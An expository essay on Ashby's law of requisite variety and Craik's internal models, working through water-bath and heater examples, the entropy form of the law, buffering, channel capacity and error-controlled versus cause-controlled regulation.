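# Ashby's law of requisite variety and Craik's internal models as limits on controllers

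## Regulators, disturbances and moving targets

A regulator, or controller, is a mechanism that keeps some quantity acceptable while outside events disturb it. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature, and an autopilot regulates an aircraft's pitch and roll. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s, treats all such mechanisms together. Its practitioners wanted to know what any regulator must have to work, whatever it is made of.

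W. Ross Ashby argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that a regulator needs variety in its responses to cancel variety in the disturbances that reach it. This raises the questions of how many different responses a controller needs and how much information it needs to select among them. Kenneth Craik had proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that a nervous system predicts events by running a small-scale model of them, which raises the question of whether a controller needs a model of the thing it controls.

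### Craik and Ashby

Craik (1914–1945) was a Scottish psychologist who studied philosophy at Edinburgh and then joined the Psychological Laboratory at Cambridge. Mollon (2020) recounts in *Kenneth Craik (1914–1945)* that the authorities constantly wanted his advice during the war, on night vision, instrument displays and the control of gunnery, and that he designed a flight simulator, the "Cambridge Cockpit", using analogue feedback systems. Husbands and Holland add in *The Ratio Club*, a history of the early British cyberneticians, that he worked on how gunners follow a target by eye and on the controls of tanks. A gunner following an aircraft is part of a loop with the sight and the gun, and the University of Cambridge (2015) traces Craik's idea of the human operator as a component in a control system to this wartime work. He wrote his only book while doing this work. He died at 31 after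 a cycling accident, on the eve of VE Day.

Ashby (1903–1972) worked as a psychiatrist and pathologist, and from 1928 he filled notebooks with thoughts on the nervous system, at first as a pastime. Haug (2016), in *The Thinking Machine*, puts the final count at 7,189 pages. Ashby wanted to explain how a brain, as a material thing, produces behaviour that keeps its owner alive. In 1948 he completed the homeostat, a machine of four identical units, each with a vane dipping into a trough of water and each sending current to the others. A push on one vane disturbed all four. The machine had no built-in plan for recovery. Each unit stepped through a random table of feedback settings until the units reached a stable combination, with its output at zero and its vane back in the middle.

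In 1944, according to Husbands and Holland, Ashby wrote to Craik that "model" was too imprecise a word and that he should use "isomorphism", the mathematical term for an exact match of structure. Craik answered with a three-page letter on knowledge and mathematical description. Ashby's complaint was fair, and much of the later argument about models in controllers depends on how exact a match the word "model" requires.

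### The water bath

One of Ashby's stock examples is a laboratory water bath controlled by a thermostat. A *disturbance*, D, might be a cold flask lowered into the bath, a patch of sunlight falling on it, or a draught from an open door. The thermostat and heater are the *regulator*, and their action is the *response*; the letter R stands for both. The water, the tank walls and the physics of heating form the *environment*, T, which combines the disturbance and the response to produce a temperature, the *outcome*, E. The *goal set* is the set of acceptable outcomes, for example all temperatures from 36 to 37°C.

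As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the heater has three settings and one of three things happens in each interval. Each entry is the temperature at the end of the interval, in degrees Celsius.

| Disturbance D | Heater off | Heater at half | Heater at full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold flask | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
| None | 34.5 | 36.5 | 38.5 |
| Sunlight | 36.5 | 38.5 | 40.5 |

The whole table, T, gives the outcome for each combination of disturbance and response. A heater stuck at half power results in three different temperatures, one for each disturbance. A regulator that uses full power for the flask, half power for the quiet interval and no power for the sunlight gets 36.5 every time.

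Ashby assumes throughout that outside considerations have already fixed the goal, such as keeping one room hot for incubation and another cold for refrigeration. Nothing in the table itself makes 36.5 better than 40.5. The goal set can be complicated. His example is a thermostat that must usually hold the water between 36 and 37°C and bring it back within a minute after a displacement of ten degrees.

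D and T are roles, and the person analysing the system decides where to draw the boundary between them. If the mains voltage varies, "full" delivers more heat at some times than at others, and the table no longer has a single entry in each cell. Ashby's remedy is to redraw the boundary and count the voltage as part of D, which may have any number of components. He treats an unknown starting temperature and several simultaneous disturbances the same way. He notes that this does not remove the difficulty, since the regulator now has to respond to a more complicated D. Almost any control problem will fit the scheme if the boundary can be redrawn like this, so a good fit is not yet evidence of anything.

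### Holding still and following

Unlike the bath, a searchlight crew has a moving target. *Tracking* is regulation in which the wanted value or the environment keeps changing, so the regulator must keep adjusting. Ashby points out that the difference between tracking and holding a value constant depends partly on which variable one watches. When a searchlight follows an aircraft accurately, its angle to the ground varies widely, while the angle between the beam and the aircraft stays at zero. In general, if an outside factor sets *y*, a regulator that holds *x* − *y* at zero makes *x* copy *y*. Any tracking task can therefore be described as holding something constant.

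This is sound algebra and lets one theory cover both cases, but the aircraft's movements are still there as part of D, and the searchlight has to respond to them as the heater responds to the flask. Ashby also warned, in an aphorism from his card index published by the Cybernetics Society, that a system "can adapt only to what is constant". On that view, a controller copes with a changing world by relying on something in it that stays the same, such as a regularity in how the target moves.

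Controllers also differ in where their information comes from. An ordinary thermostat works by *feedback*. The flask goes in, the water cools, and only then does the heater come on, so the signal has travelled from D through T to the outcome and back to R. A *feedforward* arrangement takes its signal from the disturbance directly. A switch on the laboratory door could turn up the heater before the draught had cooled anything. (Ashby calls the feedback type "error-controlled"; a regulator of the other type is cause-controlled.)

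Timing often decides whether a regulator can respond to a disturbance before it does harm or only afterwards. Ashby's basic scheme assumes that R completes its work before T begins to move, as when a mouse sees the cat and reaches its hole before the claws arrive. In other cases the harm is the only signal. The body makes more red blood cells at high altitude only after its tissues have been short of oxygen for some time, because the bone marrow gets no signal from the decision to go up the mountain. Moving targets make timing harder still. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so a gunner who aims at the aircraft's present position will miss however well he sees it. He has to aim at where the aircraft will be, and Craik counted the anti-aircraft "predictor", a device built for this job, among the machines that share the mind's power of prediction.

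### States, mappings and homomorphisms

Ashby defines a *state* of a system as any well-defined condition that an observer can recognise if it occurs again. It may be a single reading, like the temperature of the bath, or a list of readings, like a ship's latitude and longitude. A *mapping* (Ashby says "transformation") is a rule that assigns each member of one set to a member of another. The successful regulator of the water bath is a mapping from disturbances to heater settings. A mapping is one-to-one when different inputs always give different outputs, and many-to-one when some inputs share an output.

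A *homomorphism* is a mapping that preserves structure but may merge cases. For example, replacing every whole number with "even" or "odd" discards nearly everything about it, but the labels of two numbers still determine the label of their product. Even times odd is always even, and odd times odd is always odd.

For machines the structure to preserve is the succession of states. Ashby gives a machine with five states in which *a* goes to *e*, *c* goes to *a*, *d* goes to *b*, and *b* and *e* stay where they are. Now take an observer who cannot tell *a* from *d* or *b* from *e*. Call the first pair K and the second pair M, and let L stand for *c* alone. The observer sees K go to M, L go to K, and M stay put, without exception. This smaller machine is a homomorphic image of the larger one. If *f* is the rule of the full machine, *g* the rule of the small one and *h* the mapping that merges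 states, the condition is

*h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*)) for every state *x*.

A grouping of states is valid if stepping and then merging gives the same result as merging and then stepping. This fails if, for example, *a*, *b* and *c* are merged into P, and *d* and *e* into Q. P then sometimes goes to Q (when the state was really *a*) and sometimes stays at P, so the observer no longer sees a predictable machine.

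Where *h* is one-to-one and the match is complete, the homomorphism is an isomorphism, the relation Ashby had urged on Craik. Homomorphism, the looser relation, is more useful for regulators, since a thermostat doesn't need to distinguish a flask of broth from an equally cold flask of saline. But it can be too loose. Merging all five of the machine's states into one gives a machine with a single state that never changes, and the condition still holds. Ashby observes that someone who sees the machine at this level can report only that it persists. Every such machine has this image, so we may learn very little about two things from knowing only that one is a homomorphic image of the other.

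### Variety, entropy and mutual information

The *variety* of a set is the number of distinguishable elements in it, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in *bits*. An eight-sided die has a variety of eight, or 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Logarithms are convenient because independent varieties then add, so two such dice have 64 combinations, or 3 + 3 = 6 bits. Variety also depends on which elements the observer can tell apart. Ashby's example is a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. The arms have 64 combinations, but a distant observer who cannot tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36.

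Variety ignores how often each case occurs. *Entropy*, the measure that the American engineer Claude Shannon devised for communication, takes frequency into account. For cases with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

For a fair eight-sided die, every *p* is 1/8 and the entropy *H* is 3 bits, the same as the variety. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy. Ashby's example is a set of traffic lights whose four signals last 25, 5, 25 and 5 seconds. A motorist who arrives at a random moment meets them with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.08, 0.42 and 0.08, so the entropy is 1.63 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely signals.

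*Mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the entropy of the first minus the entropy that remains, on average, once the second is known:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

If you roll the eight-sided die and tell a friend only whether the result is odd or even, four equally likely faces remain. Your friend's uncertainty has dropped from 3 bits to 2, so the message carried 1 bit.

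Mutual information can differ from a simple count of errors. Ashby borrows Shannon's example of a telegraph line that carries equal numbers of 0s and 1s and gets one symbol in a hundred wrong. The line transmits 0.919 bits per symbol, not 0.99, because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. If the line were cut and the recipient tossed a coin for each symbol, about half would still be right, but the mutual information would be zero.

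The same quantity can be used to test a regulator. Ashby imagines a buyer who subjects two water baths to similar disturbances for a day and compares their temperature records. The first record rises and falls with each disturbance, and the second is almost flat. The buyer chooses the second bath because its record gives no information about what happened to it. A low figure is not enough, since a bath that stayed at 20°C all day would pass the same test but be useless for work at 37°C. Ashby therefore requires a regulator to hold the outcome within close limits, and those limits must be the desired ones.

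In the toy bath, if the three disturbances are equally likely, D has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Under the successful regulator the thermometer always reads 36.5, so the mutual information between D and E is zero. Each disturbance has its own heater setting, so the mutual information between D and R is 1.58 bits. If the heater is stuck at half power, the mutual information is 1.58 bits between D and E and zero between D and R.

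## The law of requisite variety

The toy water bath has one heater setting for each of its three disturbances. If there were a fourth disturbance, one setting would have to handle two of them, and the temperature might no longer be 36.5°C every time. Ashby wanted to know how far a regulator with a given number of responses can narrow the range of outcomes, and he derived the answer from a game.

### The table game

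Two players, D and R, use a table of letters. D picks a row, then R sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is *a*. In Ashby's first table the rows read *b a c*, *a c b* and *c b a*, so R can win every time by picking the second column against row 1, the first against row 2 and the third against row 3. R could also force *b* every time, or *c*.

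Most tables are less favourable, and Ashby thought that little could be said about tables in general. He therefore added the restriction that no column may contain the same outcome twice. This means that if the response stays fixed, different disturbances always give different outcomes. The theorem depends on this restriction because without it, R might get the same outcome from one column against several rows and would not need to tell those rows apart.

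This table, with nine disturbances and three responses, satisfies it. Each outcome is (*d* − *r*) mod 9, which is the disturbance minus the response, plus 9 if the result is negative.

| Disturbance *d* | *r* = 0 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | **0** | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | **0** |
| 3 | **3** | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | **3** | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | **3** |
| 6 | **6** | 5 | 4 |
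| 7 | 7 | **6** | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | **6** |

If R never changes its response, all nine outcomes occur. R can reduce them to three by answering disturbances 0, 1 and 2 with responses 0, 1 and 2, then repeating that sequence for disturbances 3 to 5 and 6 to 8. The bold entries show the resulting outcomes, which are 0, 3 and 6.

No strategy can leave fewer than three outcomes. An outcome appears at most once in each of the three columns, so R can get the same outcome against at most three disturbances. Nine disturbances therefore leave at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes. With *n* disturbances and *m* responses, the minimum is *n*/*m*, rounded up, so a regulator with only two responses would leave at least five outcomes here. Ashby's own proof goes down the table row by row. To keep the same outcome, R must use a new column in each row, and after *m* rows every column has been used.

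With varieties in bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*).

In the example, log₂ 9 − log₂ 3 = 3.170 − 1.585 = 1.585 bits, which is the variety of three outcomes. This inequality is the law of requisite variety. Ashby summarized it as "only variety can destroy variety".

R may be unable to reach the minimum that the inequality gives. Ashby illustrated the theorem with a nine-by-three table of letters, for which the minimum is again three, but R cannot get below five in that table because five of its rows have no letters in common with one another. The outcomes R can reach may also be the wrong ones. Suppose the goal set in the numbered table were 0, 1 and 2. It has three members, as the law requires, but against disturbance 5 the only available outcomes are 5, 4 and 3, and R also fails against 6, 7 and 8. Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum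 Cybernetics*, make the same point about control in general, that the number of reachable states matters less than whether they include the desirable ones.

A slip in writing the inequality can turn the minimum into a guarantee. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, prints it backwards, with *V*(*E*) at most *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*), which would mean that any regulator with enough responses succeeds. In fact, a regulator that uses its three responses in the wrong places can still leave all nine outcomes possible.

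### The entropy form

Ashby also proved the law with entropy in place of variety. The premise about columns becomes *H*(*E*|*R*) ≥ *H*(*D*|*R*): for someone who knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The proof starts from two ways of writing the joint entropy of D and R:

*H*(*D*) + *H*(*R*|*D*) = *H*(*R*) + *H*(*D*|*R*).

By the premise, the right-hand side is at most *H*(*R*) + *H*(*E*|*R*). That sum is the joint entropy of R and E, which can never exceed *H*(*R*) + *H*(*E*). Cancelling and rearranging gives

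*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*) + *H*(*R*|*D*).

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the response when the disturbance is known. A deterministic regulator always answers the same disturbance in the same way, so for it the term is zero and

*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*).

If the nine disturbances in the table are equally likely, the best strategy meets this bound exactly, at 1.585 bits.

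The term *H*(*R*|*D*) matters when a regulator's responses vary but depend little on the disturbance. A player who picks one of the three columns at random has a response entropy of 1.585 bits, the same as the good player. But knowing the disturbance does not reduce that uncertainty, so *H*(*R*|*D*) is also 1.585 bits, and the minimum returns to 3.170. Girolami and colleagues note that *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R*|*D*) is the mutual information between regulator and disturbance. Varied responses therefore help only as far as they depend on the disturbance, which is why Ashby could treat a regulator as a communication channel. He recalled in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, reprinted in 1991, that he saw the law's relation to Shannon's theorem on correcting errors in messages only after he had found the law.

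Because entropy is an average, it can be low even when a rare outcome is disastrous. If a mouse escapes the cat 999 times in 1,000, and the only outcomes are "alive" and "dead", the outcome entropy is about 0.011 bits, which counts as excellent regulation. Girolami and colleagues add that the entropy interpretation assumes many independent repetitions, which living things seldom get, and that single events require Ashby's original count.

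### What the environment absorbs

Real environments often don't satisfy the premise. Ashby gives a table with five rows and four columns whose third column reads *a*, *a*, *a*, *a*, *b*. R can choose that column for the first four rows and the second column, which gives *a*, for the fifth. Two responses then hold five disturbances to one outcome, although the simple formula gives a minimum of three.

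His correction is to let an outcome appear up to *k* times in a column. R can then get the same outcome against *k* times as many disturbances, and the bound falls to

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − log *k*.

The entropy version for a deterministic regulator is *H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*) − *K*, where *K* is the number of bits of disturbance that the environment absorbs while the response stays fixed. Heylighen and Joslyn call this buffering in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*.

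Suppose insulation reduces the system's nine disturbances to three distinct effects, one for disturbances 0, 1 and 2, another for 3, 4 and 5, and a third for 6, 7 and 8. A fixed response now leaves three outcomes instead of nine, so *K* is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The minimum with three responses is 3.170 − 1.585 − 1.585 = 0 bits, so the law no longer excludes a constant outcome. With perfect insulation, *K* would equal *V*(*D*), and the law would exclude nothing.

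Ashby's examples of the two extremes are a tortoise and a fencer. The tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside. The fencer wears no armour, so he has to watch his opponent and have a parry for each attack. The simple form of the law applies to the fencer's kind of defence.

Buffering and ignorance can go into one formula, which *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* credits to the systems theorist Arvid Aulin:

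*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) + *H*(*R*|*D*) − *H*(*R*) − *K*.

A designer who has the whole table doesn't need these bounds, because the requisite variety is the smallest number of columns that together contain an acceptable outcome in every row. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a butler who expects one of three guests but does not know which. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry, but the whisky adds variety without suiting any of the guests. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so the requisite variety is two.

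### The on-off heater

An ordinary room heater has only two responses, on and off, while the weather has countless states. The heater still works, which seems to refute the law.

A thermostat's goal is to keep a simplified room between 19 and 21°C. In every ten-minute interval, the room loses between 0 and 1°C to the weather, and the heater adds exactly 1°C if it is on. The thermostat turns the heater on if the interval begins below 20°C and off otherwise. A room that starts at 19.3°C with the heater on finishes between 19.3 and 20.3°C. One that starts at 20.6°C with the heater off finishes between 19.6 and 20.6°C. The temperature stays within the goal range whatever the weather does within those limits.

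Over a single interval, the law holds but has no practical effect. The loss can take 101 values, measured in hundredths of a degree, so with two responses at least 51 final temperatures remain possible. The target band contains 201 such readings, so all 51 can fit within it. If the goal were exactly 20.00°C, two responses would be far too few.

Over a longer period the losses add up, and the width of the band is no longer enough to explain the heater's success. In a simple model, each half-hour of the day is either mild, with no loss, or cold, with a loss of 3°C. Two days might start at the same temperature and have the same weather until some half-hour that is mild on one day and cold on the other. If the heater followed the same on-off sequence on both days, the two temperatures at the end of that half-hour would differ by 3°C. The band is only 2°C wide, so the room would be outside it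 on at least one of the days. Each pattern of weather therefore needs its own on-off sequence. A day has 48 half-hours and so 2⁴⁸ possible patterns, which means the heater needs at least that many sequences, about 280 trillion.

A heater with only two settings can produce many different sequences of responses over time. If it chooses a setting in each of the 144 ten-minute intervals in a day, it has 2¹⁴⁴ possible daily sequences, so its variety is one bit per interval, or 144 bits per day. People who are puzzled that such a heater can cope with varied weather have usually counted the heater's responses over one interval and the weather's states over a whole winter.

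Control theorists have a general version of this count. According to *Invariance entropy for uncertain control systems* (2022), Colonius and Kawan introduced *invariance entropy* as the exponential growth rate of the number of control functions needed to keep a system inside a given set. *Invariance Entropy in the Dust* (2026) calculates it by finding the smallest number of fixed control sequences that will keep the system inside the set, or arbitrarily close to it, from every starting state up to some time, and then measuring how fast that number grows as the time increases. Colonius and Kawan dealt with deterministic systems, where only the starting state is uncertain. The 2022 paper extends the idea to uncertain systems, in which the control functions form branching trees. In the heater example, the number needed at least doubles every half-hour.

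A heater can also fail for reasons that have little to do with how many responses it has. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a heater that is too weak for a blizzard as an example of insufficient variety, and describes one that cannot keep up with rapid changes as lacking "temporal" variety. Slowness fits Ashby's scheme, because a heater that switches less often can produce fewer sequences of settings in a day, but weakness fits less well. If the blizzard takes 1.5°C from the simplified room in every interval, a heater that adds at most 1°C cannot stop the room from cooling, whether it has two settings or a hundred. In Ashby's table, the blizzard is a row with no acceptable entry, and only a stronger heater would supply one.

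### "As complex as its environment"

People often shorten the law to the rule that a controller must be at least as complex as what it controls. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) derives this rule from Yaneer Bar-Yam's suggestion that variety is a synonym for complexity. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, states as a theorem that a regulator needs at least as much variety as its environment to control it completely. *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, an introduction to a reprint of a 1968 paper by Ashby, says that many references to the law are only loosely connected to what he wrote or distort it altogether.

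The rule does not follow from the theorem, because the theorem is about disturbances that lead to different outcomes under the same response. Most of what happens in an environment makes no such difference. A thermostat can ignore the furniture, dust and conversations in a room. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, asks whether a heating system has more states if its dial is in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. The scale doesn't change the number of states the thermostat must distinguish. If it can only switch the heater on or off, it needs to distinguish two conditions, above the set temperature and below it.

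Buffering widens the gap further. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects the strong form of the law because it leaves out *K*, and cites a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in quite a complicated environment. Heylighen and Joslyn attribute this to its blind movements, which are normally enough to bring it to a favourable place. The heater example suggests another part of the explanation, which is that two actions repeated many times produce a great many different paths.

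Variety is also a poor measure of complexity in the ordinary sense. The rule "set *r* equal to *d*" gives a different response to each of a million disturbances, but it takes one line to write. A very complicated machine may have a single on/off output. The law alone therefore does not show that a controller must have a complex internal structure.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, state the requirement more carefully. A system must be at least as complex as any set of environmental behaviours that require distinct responses from it, a condition they describe as necessary but not sufficient. They also generalise the law to several scales, because a system's complexity depends on how finely one describes it.

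The loose version leads to questionable advice. Heylighen and Joslyn recommend that a system maximise its internal variety, since the disturbances it might meet are unlimited. Berrisford replies that the law does not imply this, and that organisations that collect data they do not use often find later that the data are of low quality. Berrisford is right about the theorem, as the butler's whisky shows. Spare responses may still be worth keeping in case of surprises, but that depends on which surprises are likely and what resources the spare responses require.

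### Is the law a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called requisite variety "a limited tautology" and denied that it was a generally applicable law. Dewhurst argued that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and that designers who rely on it may miss good options. Dewhurst still thought the concept could be one strategy among others for some control problems.

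Ashby acknowledged that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. He thought its elementary forms were hardly worth stating. For example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects all need different exposures and distances must obviously have a camera with at least twenty settings. He expected the law to be useful in large systems, where the answer is not obvious.

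Whether the law is empty depends on how one counts the disturbances. Ryan does not count disturbances as distinct if the same response can counter them, and acknowledges in a footnote that the result depends heavily on this way of counting. It depends on it almost entirely. If we count only disturbances that need different responses, the definition already implies that a regulator needs that many responses, and Dewhurst's charge is correct. The method can also fail. Suppose response 1 or 2 counters disturbance A, 2 or 3 counters B, and 3 or 1 counters C. Each pair of disturbances has a response in common, but no single response works for all three.

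Ashby's version does not have this defect, because its premise does not depend on what a regulator needs. One can check the premise without a regulator by keeping the heater at one setting, letting the weather vary and recording the temperatures. The theorem's conclusion then applies to every possible regulator.

For example, an engineer might want to replace the thermostat in the simplified room with a library of a million day-long heating programmes and a perfect weather forecast for choosing among them. Each programme can cope with at most one of the mild-and-cold patterns, and after 20 half-hours there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of those. Within ten hours, then, some pattern of weather will occur that no programme in the library can cope with, so the engineer can reject the design without testing a single programme. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls the law "a very simple theorem of information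 theory" with profound consequences, which may overstate them, though the theorem can rule out a plausible design.

The tortoise's shell and the bacterium contradict the slogan but not the inequality that includes *K*. This defence works only if *K* is measured independently, with the response fixed. If someone waits until a regulator has succeeded and then picks a value of *K* that makes the inequality hold, no observation can contradict the law, and it becomes useless. Dewhurst's practical complaint is also a valid objection to the slogan, since a designer who remembers only that variety destroys variety may add heater settings when the room needs insulation.

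Ashby was not always careful about the premises. He asked how far a dictator can control a country, and answered that Hitler's control over Germany, as a regulator, "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more". He added that the future would have to test this claim, and that its chief virtue for now was to be "exact and uncompromising". But he gave no table, no goal set and no estimate of *K*. A dictator may care about only a few outcomes, and much of what millions of citizens do may not affect those outcomes. Nobody can use the theorem to calculate Hitler's control without first counting the disturbances that do affect them.

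## How much a regulator must sense

A regulator with a thousand responses can still fail if it cannot find out which one will work. Ashby therefore gave his law a second reading, in which the regulator is a channel that carries information from the disturbance to the action, and its channel capacity limits how well it can regulate.

### The regulator as a channel

With the mutual information between disturbance and response written as *I*(*D*;*R*), the entropy form of the law becomes

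*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) − *I*(*D*;*R*).

A channel's *capacity* is the most information it can carry per step, whatever code it uses. The mutual information cannot exceed the capacity, so the outcome's entropy is at least *H*(*D*) minus the capacity. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* applies this bound to AI agents and concludes that any disturbance entropy beyond the channel's capacity must show up in the output. The formula leaves out the buffering term *K*, so this conclusion holds for Ashby's fencer but not for his tortoise.

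Shannon's tenth theorem has the same form. An observer who can see both the original and the received text sends corrections over a separate channel, which can remove only as much noise as its capacity allows. For the telegraph line that gets one symbol in a hundred wrong, the correction channel needs a capacity of at least 0.081 bits per symbol, the difference between 1 bit and the 0.919 bits that the line transmits. Ashby set out the relation between the two theorems in 1958. The noise corresponds to the disturbance, the correction channel to the regulator, and the message to a constant outcome, which has zero entropy.

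Restricting a regulator's sensory input or its motor output can reduce its capacity to regulate. Ashby's examples of sensory restriction include a driver whose windscreen is obscured by rain and a railway signalman in fog, who knows the fog is there but cannot tell where his trains are. A stuck rudder is a motor restriction, since the helmsman may see the rocks but cannot change the ship's course.

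A regulator's capacity is limited by the narrowest channel between sensing and acting. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general has ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day in a code that carries 2 bits per letter, for a total of 576,000 bits a day. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Even with perfect intelligence, his orders can counter at most 360,000 bits of the enemy's manoeuvres a day, and hiring more signallers will not raise that limit.

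*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) proves a version of this for a chain with three links between a challenge and the response to it. The information that gets from one end to the other cannot exceed the information that crosses any one link. The proof assumes that the noise in each link is independent, that no other route connects challenge and response, and that no hidden common cause affects neighbouring links. The paper notes that a regulator may need less information, or none, if the challenges are predictable, if it already has the information, or if one response works against all of them. For example, the butler would not need to find out which guest was coming if all three drank sherry.

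A regulator can have ample capacity to carry information and still fail. In another of Ashby's exercises, an insect has an optic nerve of a hundred fibres, each able to carry 20 bits a second, and faces ten independent dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second. The nerve can carry 2,000 bits a second and reporting the dangers takes at most 10, but the spare capacity does not help against a danger that the insect's eyes cannot detect.

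### A jumping target

In tracking, new uncertainty arrives at every step, so the bound becomes a rate. Suppose a target jumps at each step to one of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, all equally likely whatever its last position. A pointer has to follow it, and the error is the target's position minus the pointer's. Each jump brings 3 bits of uncertainty. If the pointer stays still, different target positions give different errors, so the premise of the law holds and *K* is zero. A regulator that receives 2 bits per step therefore leaves at least 3 − 2 = 1 bit of uncertainty in the error at every step.

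A simple code reaches this minimum. The 2 bits identify one of the pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7, and the pointer goes to the lower number. The error is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its entropy is exactly 1 bit. A searchlight whose beam covers two neighbouring positions would always light the target, but a gun that has to hit the exact position would miss half the time.

A poor code wastes part of the channel. Suppose positions 0, 1 and 2 each have their own message, the other five share the fourth, and the pointer goes to 5 when the fourth message arrives. The pointer is still exactly right half the time, but its errors now range from −2 to 2 and have an entropy of 2 bits. Because the fourth message is much more common than the others, the messages carry only about 1.55 bits per step.

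Sending the missing bit a step later would not help, since the target will have jumped again by then. But most real targets move more predictably. If the eight positions form a ring and the target moves one place clockwise or anticlockwise at random, each step adds only 1 bit of uncertainty. The 2-bit channel is then more than enough, provided the regulator has found the target once and remembers its last position. Once found, a target that always moves one place clockwise requires no further information. The required rate therefore depends on how unpredictable the movement is, not on how far the target travels.

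### Error control and cause control

A regulator may sense a disturbance directly or only through its effect on the outcome. The water bath's thermostat is an *error-controlled* regulator, because it detects a cold flask only after the flask has cooled the water. A language-model judge that sees only another system's outputs is in much the same position. A *cause-controlled* regulator, such as the switch on the laboratory door, senses the disturbance itself and can act before the outcome changes.

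Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, use a cow to illustrate the difference between responding to an error and responding to its cause. An error-controlled centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools. But if an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the brain and blows ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature there rises without falling first, because the skin senses the cold air and the nervous system responds before the blood can cool. The error-controlled centre serves only as a reserve.

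Ashby argued that error control can never be perfect. All of the regulator's information about the disturbance D comes through the outcome E, so the steadier the outcome, the less information the regulator receives. If the outcome never varied, the regulator would receive no information and could not have caused the steadiness.

An error-controlled player does even worse in the table game, because the player must choose a column by a fixed rule that depends only on the outcome. For example, if the outcome is *a*, the rule gives one column, and *a* appears only once in that column, so only one disturbance can lead to *a*. The same is true of every other outcome, so different disturbances always give different outcomes and the player achieves no regulation.

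A real thermostat does better than this because it acts repeatedly and because a small error is usually harmless. Ashby explained that small errors supply the information needed to prevent large ones. Suppose the water bath is so well insulated that its temperature carries over from one interval to the next, and each interval's disturbance changes it by −2, 0 or +2°C with equal probability. If the heater never responds, the changes add up, and after 100 intervals the bath will typically be about 16°C from its starting temperature. If the heater cancels each deviation in the interval after it appears, the bath never ends an interval more than 2°C from its starting temperature. But the heater has not yet cancelled the newest disturbance, so the temperature at the end of an interval has the same entropy as the disturbance, 1.58 bits.

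Conant and Ashby conclude that error control is a primitive and inferior method whose success "can only be partial". They base this on a 1969 paper by Conant, which showed that error control preserves the flow of information from the disturbance to the outcome. Cause control can, in principle, block that flow completely.

The conclusion is right for disturbances that keep changing unpredictably. If the disturbance is constant, a regulator with memory can keep applying the right correction after the error has vanished, which is how integral control works. Calling error control "inferior" in general is also too harsh, because a cause-controlled regulator needs a sensor for every disturbance that matters, an accurate response to each, and enough time to respond. If the heater restores only 1.9 of the 2°C that each cold flask removes, the shortfalls accumulate, and a regulator that senses only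 flasks will never detect the drift, whereas a thermometer in the water would. The cow has both kinds of control, and engineers often combine them for the same reason.

### What a bit of sensing is worth

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd worked out how much a controller can gain by measuring a system before acting on it. They compared *open-loop* control, in which the action does not depend on the system's state (as with a hand brake), with *closed-loop* control, in which it does (as with a thermostat).

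Let *X* be the state of the system before the controller acts, *X*′ the state afterwards, and *C* the state of the controller, which determines the action. Let *M* be the most entropy that any one action can remove without a measurement. The entropy that closed-loop control removes then satisfies

*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*′) ≤ *M* + *I*(*X*;*C*).

The bound holds because a measurement leaves *H*(*X*|*C*) bits of uncertainty on average, and the action that follows can remove at most *M* of them. The final state therefore has at least *H*(*X*|*C*) − *M* bits of uncertainty for someone who knows *C*, and at least as many for everyone else. Subtracting this from *H*(*X*) gives the bound. Solving for *H*(*X*′) gives an inequality very much like Ashby's law, with *M* in place of *K*.

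Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be up or down. The controller can flip it or leave it alone. Without a measurement, neither action makes the position more certain, so *M* is zero. A controller that can see the switch flips it only when it is down, which removes the entire bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits of information, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

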